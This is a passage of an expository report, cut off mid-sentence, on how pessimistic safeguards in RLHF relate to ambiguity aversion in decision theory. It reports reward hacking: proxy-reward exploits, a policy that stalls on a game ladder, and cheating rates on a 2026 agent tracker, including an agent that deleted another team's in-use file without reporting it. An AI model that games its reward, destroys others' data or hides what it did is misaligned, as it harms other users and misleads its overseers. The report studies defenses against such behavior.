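# Ambiguity aversion toward a learned reward model

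## What a learned reward is, and how risk differs from ambiguity

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for known odds over unknown ones. Economists have studied it since the 1960s, mostly by asking people to bet on colored balls. It is also relevant to AI, because developers often train an AI system to maximize the score it gets from a reward model, a second model that rates each of the system's responses. The reward model learns from human comparisons, so its scores are only estimates of what people want, and some are far too high. Developers therefore add safeguards that make the system pessimistic, meaning it values an uncertain response below that response's mean estimated reward. Several of these safeguards resemble the rules economists proposed to describe people who dislike unknown odds. But pessimism can have other sources, so the resemblance alone doesn't establish whether ambiguity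 aversion explains the safeguards.

### Fitting a reward to comparisons

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called the reward, and shifts toward behavior that earned more of it. Someone has to define that reward. This is easy in chess, where a win earns 1, a loss −1 and every other position 0, as Van Roy noted in the lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025). It is hard elsewhere, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives household robots and self-driving cars as examples. The survey also lists cases where a slightly wrong reward led agents to exploit flaws in a simulator or quit a game early to avoid negative rewards. This is usually called reward hacking, meaning behavior that earns reward in a way people would not endorse.

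Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the hand-written reward with a learned one. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the basic method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they sample responses from the language model, rate them with the reward model, and adjust the language model toward higher ratings. These steps are now part of a longer training process. Where a program can check an answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers can reward correctness directly. The learned reward covers what no program can check, such as tone and other preferences that are hard to quantify.

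The fitting works as follows. A person sees a prompt x and two responses, y₁ and y₂, and picks one. The standard assumption, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, is that each response has a hidden score r(x, y) and that the difference between the scores fixes the odds of the choice:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

When two responses have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the sum of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all recorded choices. A term is large when the model assigned a low probability to the response the person picked, so training raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's.

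The comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to the score of every response to a given prompt changes none of the predicted preferences. The data also cover only some of the possible responses. In the usual setup, which *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, both responses in each pair come from the instruction-following model as it stood before reinforcement learning, so people rarely judge the kinds of responses that model rarely writes.

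### Training a policy on the learned reward

The model in training is the policy, written π, which for these purposes is just a list of probabilities over responses. The model it started from is the reference policy, π_ref. The objective, which *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) describes as widely adopted, is to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the expected reward of the policy's responses, and the second is the KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π / π_ref) over the responses the policy produces. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as the policy moves probability onto responses that were rare under the reference. The weight β sets the strength of the penalty. This method is old by the field's standards, but the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still teaches Bradley-Terry reward models and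 KL-regularized training in its chapter on human feedback.

This problem has an exact solution, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) states in full:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

Here Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving the formula for r and substituting the result into the objective gives β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The policy does not affect the first term. The second term is at most zero and equals zero exactly when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum.

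The best policy therefore multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by a factor that is exponential in the response's reward. Suppose the reference policy produces response A 99% of the time and response B 1% of the time, and the reward model scores B one point higher. With β = 1, B's share rises to about 2.7%. With a penalty one tenth as large, β = 0.1, it rises to 99.6%. These shifts occur even if the reward model is wrong about the one-point difference.

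*New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that the formula holds for any reward function, correct or not, as long as the policy is flexible enough. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) inverts the formula to recover a reward from a policy, namely β log(π / π_ref), up to a constant for each prompt. A policy that looks cautious under one reward function is therefore also the ordinary optimum for some other reward function, which makes it hard to infer an agent's attitude to uncertainty from its behavior.

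### Why training favors overrated responses

The true reward is what people would endorse on full consideration. The learned reward is a stand-in for it, which Lambert calls "at best a proxy objective". This proxy equals the true reward plus an error. Even if the errors average zero over all responses, so that a response picked at random has an expected error of zero, a response picked for its high score tends to be overrated. For example, if 1,000 responses are equally good and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring response will be overrated by about 3.2 points on average. If the responses differ in quality and the errors are larger for strange responses than for ordinary ones, a search for high scores will often select a strange, mediocre response with a large error in its favor.

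Reinforcement learning is a search of this kind, and a persistent one. Early on, the policy picks up real improvements, and proxy and true reward rise together. Later, more of the remaining gains in score come from error. When the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls, the policy is overoptimizing. The drift away from the reference policy makes this worse, since the policy is heading toward responses of a sort that nobody compared when the reward model was in training. (Asking people for their judgment at every stage would cost too much, so experiments usually let a larger "gold" reward model play the part of the true reward, a device that *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* credits to Gao and colleagues in 2023.)

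Sometimes a very small error in the reward is enough to produce the worst possible policy. Van Roy gives an example with three states. The first earns nothing, the second costs 1 per step, and the third is the goal, which pays a large sum M. The agent can reach the goal only through the second state, and after each visit to the goal it returns to the first state, where it usually waits a long time before leaving. Someone then writes a proxy reward that credits the second state with M/20, on the plausible ground that it lies on the way to the goal. If M = 1,000 and a round trip takes 100 steps, repeating the trip earns 10.5 per step under the proxy, while staying in the second state earns 50. The policy that maximizes the proxy therefore stays there forever. Its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest any policy can get, compared with about 10 for repeating the trip.

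The same thing happened when a model learned the reward from comparisons. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player has to climb a ladder to reach a key. People comparing short clips of play presumably preferred clips that showed progress toward the key. Van Roy reports that the resulting policy stalled at the top of the ladder.

Better models have not ended reward hacking. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan opened its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* to the public. It measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, covering 20 models and averaging each model's results over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and its GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, while Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports the highest rate, 62.8%, for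 Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent was asked to free up space in a build cache that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

These figures come from finished products, which developers probably trained on a mixture of learned rewards and automatic checks, so they can't show how much of the cheating is due to a learned reward. But some current models still often earn a score without doing the job, while others rarely do.

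This report considers three safeguards against responses that the reward model overrates. The KL penalty penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference policy. A pessimistic ensemble combines several separately trained reward models and scores each response below their mean. It uses either the lowest score any member gives (the worst-member rule) or the mean minus a multiple of the variance across members (the variance-penalty rule). The third safeguard is a robust version of the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard description of a sequential problem in terms of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. In a robust MDP, the agent looks for the policy that does best in the worst case over a plausible set, which contains all the transition probabilities or reward functions that the agent takes seriously.

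### Ellsberg's urns

The terms used to sort these safeguards come from an argument about gambling. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage published a set of axioms for choice under uncertainty. Anyone who obeys them acts as if she assigned a definite probability to every event and chose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the outcomes' values to her, weighted by their probabilities. On this view, it makes no difference whether the probabilities come from counting balls in an urn or from a hunch.

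Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 paper *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* describes choices that violate those axioms. Urn I holds 100 balls, each red or black, in a proportion that the bettor does not know. Urn II holds 50 red balls and 50 black. A correct bet on the color of a drawn ball pays $100. Within either urn, most people don't care which color they bet on. But most would rather draw from Urn II than from Urn I, whether they are betting on red or on black.

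No single prior (one fixed set of probabilities) can produce both choices. Let p be the bettor's probability of red in Urn I. If the bettor prefers Urn II when red wins, p must be below one half. If the bettor also prefers Urn II when black wins, 1 − p must be below one half, so p must be above one half.

Suspecting that the experimenter has loaded Urn I against one color does not explain why bettors prefer Urn II whichever color wins. A bettor who suspects a shortage of red balls has reason to avoid Urn I when red wins, but to choose it when black wins. A prior that favors neither color does not explain the preference either. Averaging over every possible mixture then gives a one-half chance of red in Urn I, the same as in Urn II, so the bettor would have no reason to prefer either urn.

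Ellsberg's other example uses one urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Each of its four bets pays $100 or nothing.

| Bet | Wins on | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| I | red | 1/3 |
| II | black | anywhere from 0 to 2/3 |
| III | red or yellow | anywhere from 1/3 to 1 |
| IV | black or yellow | 2/3 |

People very often prefer bet I to II, and also IV to III. If these preferences reflect probabilities, the first requires P(red) > P(black). The second requires P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), which reduces to P(black) > P(red) and contradicts the first. Suspicion about the urn's contents doesn't explain the pattern either, since a bettor who expects few black balls must expect many yellow ones, and should then like bet III. The pattern violates Savage's sure-thing principle. Bets I and II both pay nothing on yellow, and bets III and IV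 both pay $100 on yellow, so on Savage's view yellow should not affect either comparison, and anyone who prefers I to II should prefer III to IV.

Risk aversion can't explain the pattern. Each bet has only two possible payoffs, so we can set the utility of $100 to 1 and the utility of nothing to 0. The expected utility of a bet is then its probability of winning, however cautious the bettor is about money. Fear of the worst outcome doesn't explain the pattern either, as Ellsberg noted, because all four bets can end with nothing. But a bettor who compares the lowest chance of winning in each row of the table makes exactly the usual choices. This is the basic idea behind maxmin expected utility, the best-known formal rule for ambiguity aversion.

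Ellsberg gathered answers informally, many of them from fellow theorists. Paul Samuelson and Gérard Debreu kept to the axioms. Others, including Savage by Ellsberg's account, violated them and, after thinking it over, decided to keep doing so. A minority preferred the unknown odds. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, report that later experiments confirmed the typical preference for known odds. This preference is common, and for at least some thoughtful people it is not a careless mistake. That doesn't make it reasonable, and Samuelson and Debreu evidently thought people should follow the axioms instead.

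### Risk aversion and ambiguity aversion come apart

In this debate, risk came to mean uncertainty with known probabilities, as with Urn II, and ambiguity came to mean uncertainty with unknown probabilities, as with Urn I. Ellsberg traced ambiguity to the "amount, type, reliability and 'unanimity' of information" behind a judgment. Unanimity is relevant when several reward models score the same response differently.

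A risk-averse person dislikes spread in outcomes even when she knows the odds. A bet on Urn II pays $50 on average, so she is risk averse if she would sell it for $40. Expected utility theory represents this with a concave utility function, in which each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. An ambiguity-averse person prefers known odds to unknown odds for the same prizes, whichever color wins. If she preferred the known odds for only one winning color, she might just believe that color is less likely to be drawn from the urn with unknown odds.

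A person can be averse to risk without being averse to ambiguity, or averse to ambiguity without being averse to risk. Suppose one bettor values a draw from Urn II at $50 and a draw from Urn I at $35, whether she bets on red or black. She is risk neutral but averse to ambiguity. A second bettor who values all of these bets at $40 is averse to risk but, in Machina and Siniscalchi's terms, ambiguity neutral. A third who would pay more for Urn I than for Urn II on both colors is ambiguity loving, and he could still be averse to risk. We can test for risk aversion by offering a choice between a sure sum and a bet on Urn II, and for ambiguity aversion by offering a choice between the two urns, first for a bet on red and then for a bet on black.

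### Noise in the judgments, ignorance about the reward

Reward models involve both risk and ambiguity, but a single score doesn't distinguish them. If seven of ten people prefer the first of two responses, the Bradley-Terry formula gives it a lead of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points. If 7,000 of 10,000 people prefer it, the lead is the same. In the large sample, the remaining uncertainty is almost all risk, because nobody can say what the next person will pick but the odds are known, much as they are for Urn II. In the small sample, the odds themselves are in doubt, and the real share could easily be 50% or 85%. The training objective contains only the fitted score, so a policy that maximizes it treats the two cases alike.

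More comparisons reduce this ignorance but not the noise. Some ignorance, though, remains however much of the same kind of data is collected. Van Roy observes that people's choices often reflect what they expect to happen later. Someone choosing between two cars, for example, cares how each will age. From such choices alone, a standard method can't tell whether people value a thing for itself or as a step toward something else, so a policy can learn to climb a ladder as if that were the goal. Fitting the same model to a million more clips judged in the same way would repeat the mistake with greater statistical confidence. More of the same data also doesn't help with responses unlike anything in the comparisons, where the score is an extrapolation.

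A Bayesian would put a probability on each candidate reward function, and an agent that fully trusts those probabilities faces only risk. The case for calling the uncertainty ambiguity rests on doubt about the probabilities themselves. An agent can have a best guess and still doubt it. Ellsberg was willing to suppose that people can always form some best guess about the odds, but he claimed that they can also ask how reliable the guess is, and that the answer affects what they choose.

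Suppose three reward models score response A at 4, 4 and 4, and response B, which is odd but impressive, at 9, 5 and 1. B has the higher mean, 5 against 4, but a pessimistic system picks A. Three explanations could justify this choice. Under ambiguity aversion, the system has no trusted weights for averaging the three models, so it uses B's lowest score, 1. Under risk aversion, it weights the models equally and values B at 5 on average, but penalizes the spread. The third explanation is that B ranked near the top in a search over thousands of responses, and responses that reach the top this way are usually overrated. A corrected estimate for B might be 3.5, in which case plain expected value also favors A, without any special attitude to uncertainty.

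## The case for ambiguity aversion: choosing by the worst plausible reward

Human comparisons rule out reward functions that predict the recorded choices badly. Many other functions still fit those choices, and they can assign very different rewards to responses that nobody compared. For example, the clips from *Montezuma's Revenge* fit a reward for getting the key, but they may fit a reward for being high on the ladder about as well. The clips don't determine whether the first reward is 60% or 90% likely. A Bayesian can assign such probabilities, but she has to supply them herself, and a policy trained to maximize the resulting average reward will depend on her choice.

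Someone who takes this seriously would report the evidence as a set of plausible reward functions, with no probabilities attached. An agent can't average over the set without probabilities, so it needs another way to choose. The best-known proposal is to value each option by the lowest score that any reward function in the set gives it.

### From unanimity to the worst case

In *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010) give an argument for this rule that starts from the evidence. They distinguish choices that a person can prove right from those that nobody can prove wrong. She can prove that one option is at least as good as another when every probability distribution in her set gives the first option at least as high an expected utility as the second. For reward models, the equivalent is that every plausible reward function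 scores the first option at least as high as the second.

This unanimity rule leaves many pairs unranked. Suppose, as before, that three reward models score response A at 4, 4 and 4 and response B at 9, 5 and 1. Two models score B higher and one scores A higher, so neither response can be proved better, but the system still has to respond.

Gilboa and colleagues therefore add two conditions on the choices a person finally makes. The first, consistency, requires her choices to follow every preference she can prove. The second, caution, applies when one option is certain, as A is here. She must treat the certain option as at least as good as the uncertain one, unless she can prove that the uncertain one is at least as good.

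Together the two conditions imply that B is worth exactly 1, its lowest score. If B were worth a sure 3, the system would prefer it to a sure 2. But one model scores B at 1, so nobody can prove that B is at least as good as a sure 2, and Caution rules out the preference. The same reasoning excludes every value above 1. B also can't be worth only a sure 0.5, because all three models score it above 0.8, which by Consistency makes it at least as good as a sure 0.8. Similar reasoning excludes every other value below 1. If ties go to the certain option, the full theorem needs only the further assumptions that the final choices are complete, transitive and continuous, and that the provable preferences meet some standard conditions.

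The argument depends almost entirely on Caution, which the paper describes as a demanding assumption. Caution would be a timid rule for everyday choices such as picking a restaurant, but it is easier to defend for a policy in training. There, the certain option is usually close to the model's existing behavior, and the uncertain one is a response that a search selected for its high score. A developer who will have to justify the result to other people can reasonably ask for proof before leaving familiar behavior.

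The argument also doesn't settle how large the set should be. Gilboa and colleagues compare deciding what counts as hard evidence to choosing a significance level in statistics, and both are partly matters of judgment. So the view replaces a subjective choice of weights with a subjective choice of boundary.

### The maxmin formula and its axioms

Gilboa and Schmeidler had derived the same rule in 1989 from conditions on choices alone. In their framework, an act gives an outcome for each possible state of the world. To apply it to reward models, let the states be the candidate reward functions and let the acts be policies, since a policy earns a different amount under each candidate. The value of an act f is

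V(f) = min over p in C of E_p[u(f)],

where u is a utility function and C is a closed, convex set of probability distributions over the states. This is maxmin expected utility. If C contains every distribution over a plausible set R of reward functions, the minimum puts all the probability on the worst of them, and the value of a policy π becomes

V(π) = min over r in R of E_π[r(x, y)].

Two axioms separate this rule from ordinary expected utility. The standard independence axiom requires that if an act f is at least as good as an act g, then mixing each with the same third act h, in the same proportions, preserves the ranking. Certainty independence requires this only when h is constant, meaning that it gives the same outcome in every state. Uncertainty aversion adds a weak preference for hedging, so a mixture of two equally good acts is at least as good as either.

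Gilboa and colleagues illustrate the difference with two states and no information about which is true. Act f yields 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, and act g does the reverse, so by symmetry the person is indifferent between them. An equal mixture of f and g yields 0.5 in both states, which removes the uncertainty, while a mixture of f with itself is just f. Full independence requires indifference between these two mixtures, so hedging adds no value. Under maxmin, f and g are each worth 0 and their equal mixture is worth 0.5.

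Mixing with a constant act provides no such hedge. If we mix each of f and g equally with a sure 10, the results pay (5.5, 5) and (5, 5.5), which are as symmetric as the originals. Someone who rejects the stronger axiom can therefore still reasonably accept certainty independence.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person's preferences satisfy these two axioms, along with completeness, transitivity, continuity and monotonicity, exactly when she chooses as if by the maxmin formula. (Monotonicity means that an act at least as good in every state is at least as good overall.) But the set C in this theorem comes from the person's choices and may not match any body of evidence. The 2010 argument is more useful for reward models because it starts with a set that the evidence supports and shows that the same set determines the choices.

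### Ellsberg's mixture of best estimate and worst case

Pure maxmin ignores any information about which members of the set are more plausible. Ellsberg thought this discarded too much, and the rule he proposed in 1961 gives each action x the index

ρ · est(x) + (1 − ρ) · min(x).

Here est(x) is the action's expected payoff under the best-estimate probabilities, and min(x) is its lowest expected payoff over all the distributions that still seem reasonable. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, measures confidence in the best estimate. The person picks the action with the highest index.

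Ellsberg applied the rule to his urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. He set the utility of $100 to 6 and ρ to 1/4, and took equal chances for the three colors as the best estimate. The index is then 2 for a bet on red, 0.5 for black, 2.5 for red or yellow, and 4 for black or yellow. This matches the common pattern of choices, in which people prefer red to black but prefer black or yellow to red or yellow. If a sample from the urn raises ρ to 3/4, the indices become 2, 1.5, 3.5 and 4, so the order is the same but the gap within each pair is smaller. At ρ = 1 these gaps vanish and the person maximizes expected utility.

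Response B has a mean reward of 5 and a minimum of 1, so its index is 1 + 4ρ. Response A has an index of 4, so a system using this rule chooses A until ρ, its confidence in the average, exceeds 3/4.

Ellsberg's rule is also a maxmin rule over a smaller set of distributions. If we move every distribution in the original set a fraction ρ of the way toward the best estimate, the lowest expected payoff over the new set equals Ellsberg's index. With ρ = 1/4, the chance of black runs from 1/12 to 7/12 instead of from 0 to 2/3, so the lowest expected payoff is 6 × 1/12 = 0.5, as above. Choosing between pure maxmin and Ellsberg's compromise therefore means choosing how large the plausible set should be.

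Ellsberg described his bettor's attitude as "conservatism, not pessimism", because she doesn't expect the worst but acts as though it were somewhat more likely than her best estimate implies. (He used "pessimism" only for beliefs that are actually gloomy, a narrower sense than is usual in machine learning.) He also imagined a follower of Savage objecting that the estimate already includes the bad cases with their proper weights, so the rule counts them twice. His bettor replies that the estimate itself may be unreliable. By following the rule, she favors actions whose value doesn't depend much on which estimate is right, without giving up too much if her best guess is good.

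Ellsberg pointed out that his rule often favors current practice over innovation, because people know the odds of familiar actions better. He expected some readers to think better of the rule for this reason and others to think worse of it. For a language model, the familiar actions are the responses that people have already compared, so whether this preference is a virtue depends on how good those responses are.

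### Ensembles as plausible sets

The worst-member rule, which is still in use, applies maxmin to a small plausible set, the members of a reward ensemble. Following earlier work by Coste and colleagues, *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) scores each response by the lowest reward any ensemble member gives it. The method outputs the policy that would maximize this minimum under a KL penalty, without having to run that optimization. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives the same rule as an extreme case of a formula that also has a Bayesian interpretation, so developers may also arrive at the rule that way.

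Comparisons determine only the differences between a model's scores, so taking a minimum across reward models requires care. Suppose one model scores responses C and D at 2 and 1, and another scores them at 0 and 3. The lowest scores are 0 for C and 1 for D, so the rule picks D. Now add 10 to both scores from the second model. It still predicts the same human choices, but the lowest scores are now 2 for C and 1 for D, so the rule picks C. The models therefore need a common zero point. The 2026 method sets it by subtracting, for each model, an average score over responses in the data that the model did not train on. Certainty independence doesn't solve this problem, because it protects a ranking against adding the same constant under every reward function, and here the constants differ.

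The larger worry is that none of a handful of similar models may be close to the true reward, which experiments on ensembles would have to test.

### Confidence sets and what they guarantee

Statistics offers a more principled way to build the set. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the true reward is linear, r(x, y) = w · φ(x, y). Here φ is a known list of d features, which in practice come from a language model with its last layer removed, and w is an unknown list of weights. Fitting the weights to n comparisons gives an estimate ŵ. The plausible set then contains every w close enough to ŵ:

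(w − ŵ)ᵀ Σ (w − ŵ) ≤ b².

The matrix Σ records how much the compared responses differed in each direction of feature space. The set is narrow in directions where they differed a lot and wide in directions where they hardly differed, since w can change a lot in the latter and still fit the data.

A pessimistic learner values each policy by the lowest reward in this set. Let v be the average features of the policy's responses minus a fixed reference vector, which sets the zero point. If Σ is invertible, the minimum has an exact form:

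ŵ · v − b · √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v).

The first term is the fitted value. The second is a penalty that grows as the policy moves in directions the comparisons rarely tested.

Zhu and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy chosen this way falls short of the best policy by an amount of order √((d + log(1/δ))/n), so four times as many comparisons roughly halve the shortfall. They also proved that, under the same assumptions, picking the response with the highest fitted score has an average shortfall that, for some problems, stays at 0.1 or more for every n above 1. This can happen when a response appears in only one comparison. If it won by luck, the fit may score it as high as the model allows, and a million further comparisons among other responses won't correct the score.

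A simpler case shows why the worst-case rule does better. Suppose the data give each response an interval that contains its true reward, and the agent picks the response with the highest lower end. The true reward of its pick is at least that lower end, which is at least the lower end for the best response. So the agent loses at most the width of the best response's interval. An agent that picks the highest point estimate can lose an amount that depends on the largest error across all responses. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) concludes more generally that a pessimistic learner loses reward only by underestimating the best option. This is a large advantage for a language model, which has far more possible responses than anyone could compare.

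*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) extends these results to systems that draw several responses and keep the one with the highest lower bound. Li, Yang and Wang (2023) extend them to sequences of choices in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*.

These guarantees have two conditions. The first is coverage, meaning that the data must contain enough information about responses like those of the best policy. Li and colleagues argue that the convergence result of Zhu and colleagues implicitly relies on coverage. If nobody compared anything like the best response, its interval is wide and the bound is weak. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that a pessimistic policy avoids regions where the data are uninformative, even if the true value there is high.

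The second condition is that the true reward lies in the set. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024) prove a similar rate for a pessimistic policy in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, but warn that the estimated reward may be systematically biased if the features can't express what people want. More data would then shrink the set around the wrong reward.

The theorems show that choosing by the worst plausible reward leads to good results when these conditions hold. An agent with no dislike of ambiguity could adopt the rule for that reason alone. So the theorems strongly support the rule, but they are weaker support for ambiguity aversion as its explanation.

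### Training the reward model to be pessimistic

A neural reward model has no exact confidence set to minimize over. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, replace the set with a penalty for fitting the data badly. Their method, called PET, looks for the reward model r that solves

min over r of max over π of { E_π[r] − E_π_ref[r] + c · L(r) }.

The first two terms give the policy's score relative to the reference policy, which again fixes the zero point. L(r) is the ordinary prediction loss on the human comparisons, and c is its weight. The reward model is trained to score the best available policy no higher than the reference, but the loss term penalizes it for every human choice that it predicts worse.

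Training starts from an ordinary reward model. At each step, a language model generates 64 responses to a prompt, and the current reward model scores them. PET then adjusts the reward model to lower the highest score relative to the score of the reference policy's response, while keeping the loss on human comparisons low. This adjustment barely raises the loss if the high score was an extrapolation, but raises it substantially if the comparisons supported the score well.

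Xu and colleagues tested the method on summarization, with models of about a billion parameters. They trained policies on the ordinary reward model and on the pessimistic one, with and without a KL penalty. A larger language model then judged how often each policy's summaries beat human-written ones.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Wins against human summaries | KL divergence from the reference policy |
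|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | no | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | no | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, training failed badly on the ordinary reward model but not on the pessimistic one. This is good evidence that the worst-case reward removed most of the errors the policy would otherwise have exploited. The pessimistic policy also moved very far from the reference policy without losing quality, so distance alone does not make a policy bad. Combining the pessimistic reward model with a KL penalty gave a lower score than using either alone, which suggests the combination was too cautious.

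The evidence that PET beats the KL penalty is weaker, because the difference between 40.8% and 40.2% is tiny. PET did better on a second task, writing positive continuations of movie reviews, where the true reward was available because the model that supplied the preference labels also did the scoring. PET reached 98.3%, compared with 91.8% for ordinary training with a KL penalty and 95.0% for direct preference optimization. Both experiments used small models and narrow tasks. The guarantee that Xu and colleagues prove for their method again assumes that the reward model can represent the true reward.

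### Robust Markov decision processes

Agents that act over many steps may also be wrong about what their actions lead to, a problem that robust MDPs address. *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity* (Blesch and Eisenhauer, 2021) uses the example of a manager who must decide when to replace a fleet's buses, with only limited data on how many miles they will run. The paper's plausible set contains every distribution of mileage that the data can't reject at a chosen confidence level, whereas the usual practice is to plan as if the best estimate were correct.

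In *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026) explicitly assume a decision maker who is "risk neutral but ambiguity averse". Suppose an action pays 10 with a probability somewhere between 0.3 and 0.6, and the alternative is a sure 4. If the agent knew the probability was 0.45, it would take the gamble, which is worth 4.5 on average, regardless of the spread. Knowing only the range, it values the gamble at 3, its worst-case average, and takes the 4. Ambiguity aversion is an assumption of the model, not a finding, but the phrase shows that researchers in this field describe their agents in the same terms economists use for Ellsberg's bettors.

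The agent solves the problem with the robust Bellman equation. Let v(s) be the worst-case value of being in state s, let γ be a discount factor between 0 and 1, and let P(s) be the plausible set of transition probabilities from s. Then

v(s) = max over π(· | s) of min over p in P(s) of Σ_a π(a | s) Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) · [r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′)].

The part in square brackets is the reward for one step plus the discounted value of the next state. The inner sums average this over actions and next states. The minimum gives the least favorable probabilities, and the maximum gives the best response to them. Repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any initial guess for v converges to the solution.

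Ho and colleagues treat the rewards as known and the transitions as uncertain, but the same equation can represent doubt about the reward. If an action leaves a person either satisfied, for a reward of 1, or dissatisfied, for a reward of 0, then its expected reward equals the probability of satisfaction, and is unknown when that probability is unknown.

Bäuerle and Rieder (2019), in *Markov Decision Processes under Ambiguity*, begin from Ellsberg's urns and define a criterion with adjustable aversion to uncertainty about the model. At one extreme it gives the Bayesian solution, and at the other, the robust MDP solution.

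### Rectangular sets and the value of hedging

These methods all choose by the worst case, but they differ in how they let it vary. Suppose there are two plausible reward models. The first scores response 1 at 1 and response 2 at 0, and the second reverses these scores.

The worst-member rule gives each response its own lowest score, which is 0 for both. Every policy then has a value of 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer one to another. The agent can instead apply the minimum to each policy as a whole. A policy that gives response 1 with probability q earns q under the first model and 1 − q under the second, so its worst case is the smaller of the two. This is highest at q = 0.5, where the policy earns 0.5 whichever model is right.

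The two calculations differ because they assume different sets of plausible reward models. A set is rectangular if the worst case can be picked separately for each state and action. The set containing only these two models is not rectangular, since neither scores both responses at 0. The worst-member rule in effect adds the missing combinations of scores, including a model that scores both responses at 0. That model determines the result, though nobody found it plausible. Hedging between the responses doesn't help under that model because both fail together.

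So per-response pessimism loses the preference for hedging called uncertainty aversion. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) draws a similar distinction between pessimism about whole policies and pessimism about values. It gives an example with one state and two actions in which pessimism about values leads to a worse decision.

A mixed policy provides safety on average over many users, though each user still gets one response, which is either good or bad. Ellsberg mentioned the same device for his urns. If a bettor can choose the color, she can toss a fair coin to decide between red and black, and her chance of winning from Urn I is then one half, whatever the urn contains. Language models already choose their words partly at random, so hedging this way requires nothing extra. But it doesn't help someone who judges the worst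 case after the coin has landed.

An agent can sometimes hedge without randomizing. For example, two equally common prompts might each have a safe response that both reward models score at 0.4. Each prompt also has a bold response. The first model scores the first prompt's bold response at 1 and the second prompt's at 0, and the second model does the reverse. An agent that considers each prompt separately finds that each bold response has a worst case of 0, so it chooses the safe responses and averages 0.4. An agent that compares the worst-case averages of whole policies would instead give both bold responses, which average 0.5 under either model.

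Versions of robust MDPs differ on this point. In an (s, a)-rectangular set, an imagined adversary picks the worst transition probabilities separately for every state and action, much as the worst-member rule treats each response separately. In an s-rectangular set, the adversary still treats each state separately but must pick the probabilities for all of its actions together. That would preserve the hedge between responses 1 and 2, though not the one across prompts. It also explains why, as Ho and colleagues report, some optimal policy never randomizes with (s, a)-rectangular sets, while every optimal policy may have to randomize with s-rectangular sets. They add that s-rectangular sets are less conservative and typically lead to better performance.

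The reason for accepting rectangular sets is mostly computational. For general plausible sets, even finding the worst case for a fixed policy is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large instance in reasonable time. Rectangular sets let an agent work backward one state at a time, and they also affect whether its plans stay consistent as it learns. A system that gives a single response to each prompt needs them less. With an ensemble of five reward models, a developer can average a policy's score under each model and take the lowest of the five averages. The confidence-set method of *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) also takes its minimum once for each policy. The worst-member rule takes a minimum for each response, which makes it more cautious than maxmin over the ensemble requires.

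## The penalty for drifting from the original model as a worst-case rule

A policy's expected reward minus the KL penalty always equals the lowest expected reward that the policy earns over a certain set of altered reward functions. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) proves this for the KL penalty and for a wider family of penalties. The equality holds even though the KL penalty uses a single reward model and its formula contains no minimum and no set of plausible reward functions. If the equality is enough to establish ambiguity aversion, developers have been building ambiguity aversion into language models for years, probably without meaning to.

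### From a penalty to a set of reward functions

Take a single prompt, and let Δ(y) be an amount that an imagined adversary subtracts from the reward of response y. A positive Δ(y) is a markdown and a negative one is a markup. The claim is that

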